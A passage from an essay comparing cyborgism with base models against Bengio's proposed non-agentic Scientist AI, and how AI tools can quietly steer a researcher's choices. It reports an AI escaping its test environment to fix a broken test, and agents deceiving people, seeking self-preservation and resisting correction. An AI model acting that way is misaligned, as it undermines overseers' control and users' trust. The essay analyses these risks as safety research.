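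Both arguments explain why people would choose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, adds that developers may not have a free choice, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The page also says that laboratories are deliberately making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. This claim about laboratories is easy to confirm from the products on sale. The claim about training applies to cyborgism only to the extent that base models go through the same kind of training, and cyborgism proposes using them because they don't.

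### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal also aims for useful AI without goals, but would design a new system to be that way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues argue that current training methods can lead agents to deceive people or pursue goals nobody specified, such as self-preservation. They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI that would be "trustworthy and safe by design". It could help researchers, including those working on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail for agents that others build despite the risks.

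The two proposals share a diagnosis but require different things from the AI. Kees and janus value a base model's erratic output because a person who keeps only the best of many continuations gains from variety. janus even made deliberate use of the model's tendency to make things up. But a scientific assistant or guardrail that people are meant to trust has to be reliable, since nobody will sift through its answers for a good one.

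Kees and janus's objection to oracles would then also apply to a Scientist AI, at least if it works by answering questions. Such a system would need accuracy, coherence over long arguments and access to current facts, and they think research on these abilities helps developers build agents. Bengio and colleagues hope that developers can have the benefits of innovation without following the present path. Who is right depends on whether developers can train a system to have these abilities without also training it to pursue goals, which neither work settles.

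A Scientist AI could keep hidden preferences out of a decision when the user knows which questions to ask. The battery scientist could ask it how likely a simulation's prediction is to hold at −20 °C, and how likely a laboratory test is to settle the matter. If the probabilities are accurate, she can combine them with her own view of costs and risks, and her preferences alone determine the choice. But when she asks for the most important considerations, the system has to select some and omit others, and a list of true statements can be as biased as a list of good papers. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would not necessarily stop another agent's preference for simulation from shaping her shortlist either, because a guardrail checks for harmful actions and the shortlist contains only sound work.

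### What the remedy removes

Replacing an agent with a base model removes the kind of influence that Kees and janus feared most, in which an agent coordinates many steps to serve its preferences and resists correction. If the scientist prunes a branch, the model doesn't look for another way to reach the same end. The exception is when the model simulates a character with its own goals, but such a character lasts only as long as the text supports it.

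A plain tendency remains even if the AI has no preferences. It still affects which ideas she sees, and it affects the result most when she has no firm view. Gwern makes a similar point about Google Maps and Waze, which seem only to list routes. So many drivers follow their directions that the apps alter traffic, and sometimes make it worse, without needing a goal.

But the surviving influence is easier to examine. Kees and janus note that a base model's predicted probabilities can be inspected, and Loom can display them as a heatmap over the words. The scientist could change one sentence in her document and see how far the balance between simulation and laboratory work moves, or generate 200 continuations and count how many favour simulation. She would only think to count if she already suspected a lean towards simulation, and the probabilities wouldn't show why the model has it. But she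 could detect a slight lean in an afternoon, whereas detecting it from her agent's shortlists would take 52 of them.

Developers could offer much of the same benefit and keep the agent by letting users rerun a choice many times and see the options the agent rejected. Most of the preferences that researchers have measured in real tasks, such as favoring certain websites, look more like tendencies than goals. For those, showing users the alternatives probably helps more than removing a goal the agent may not have had.
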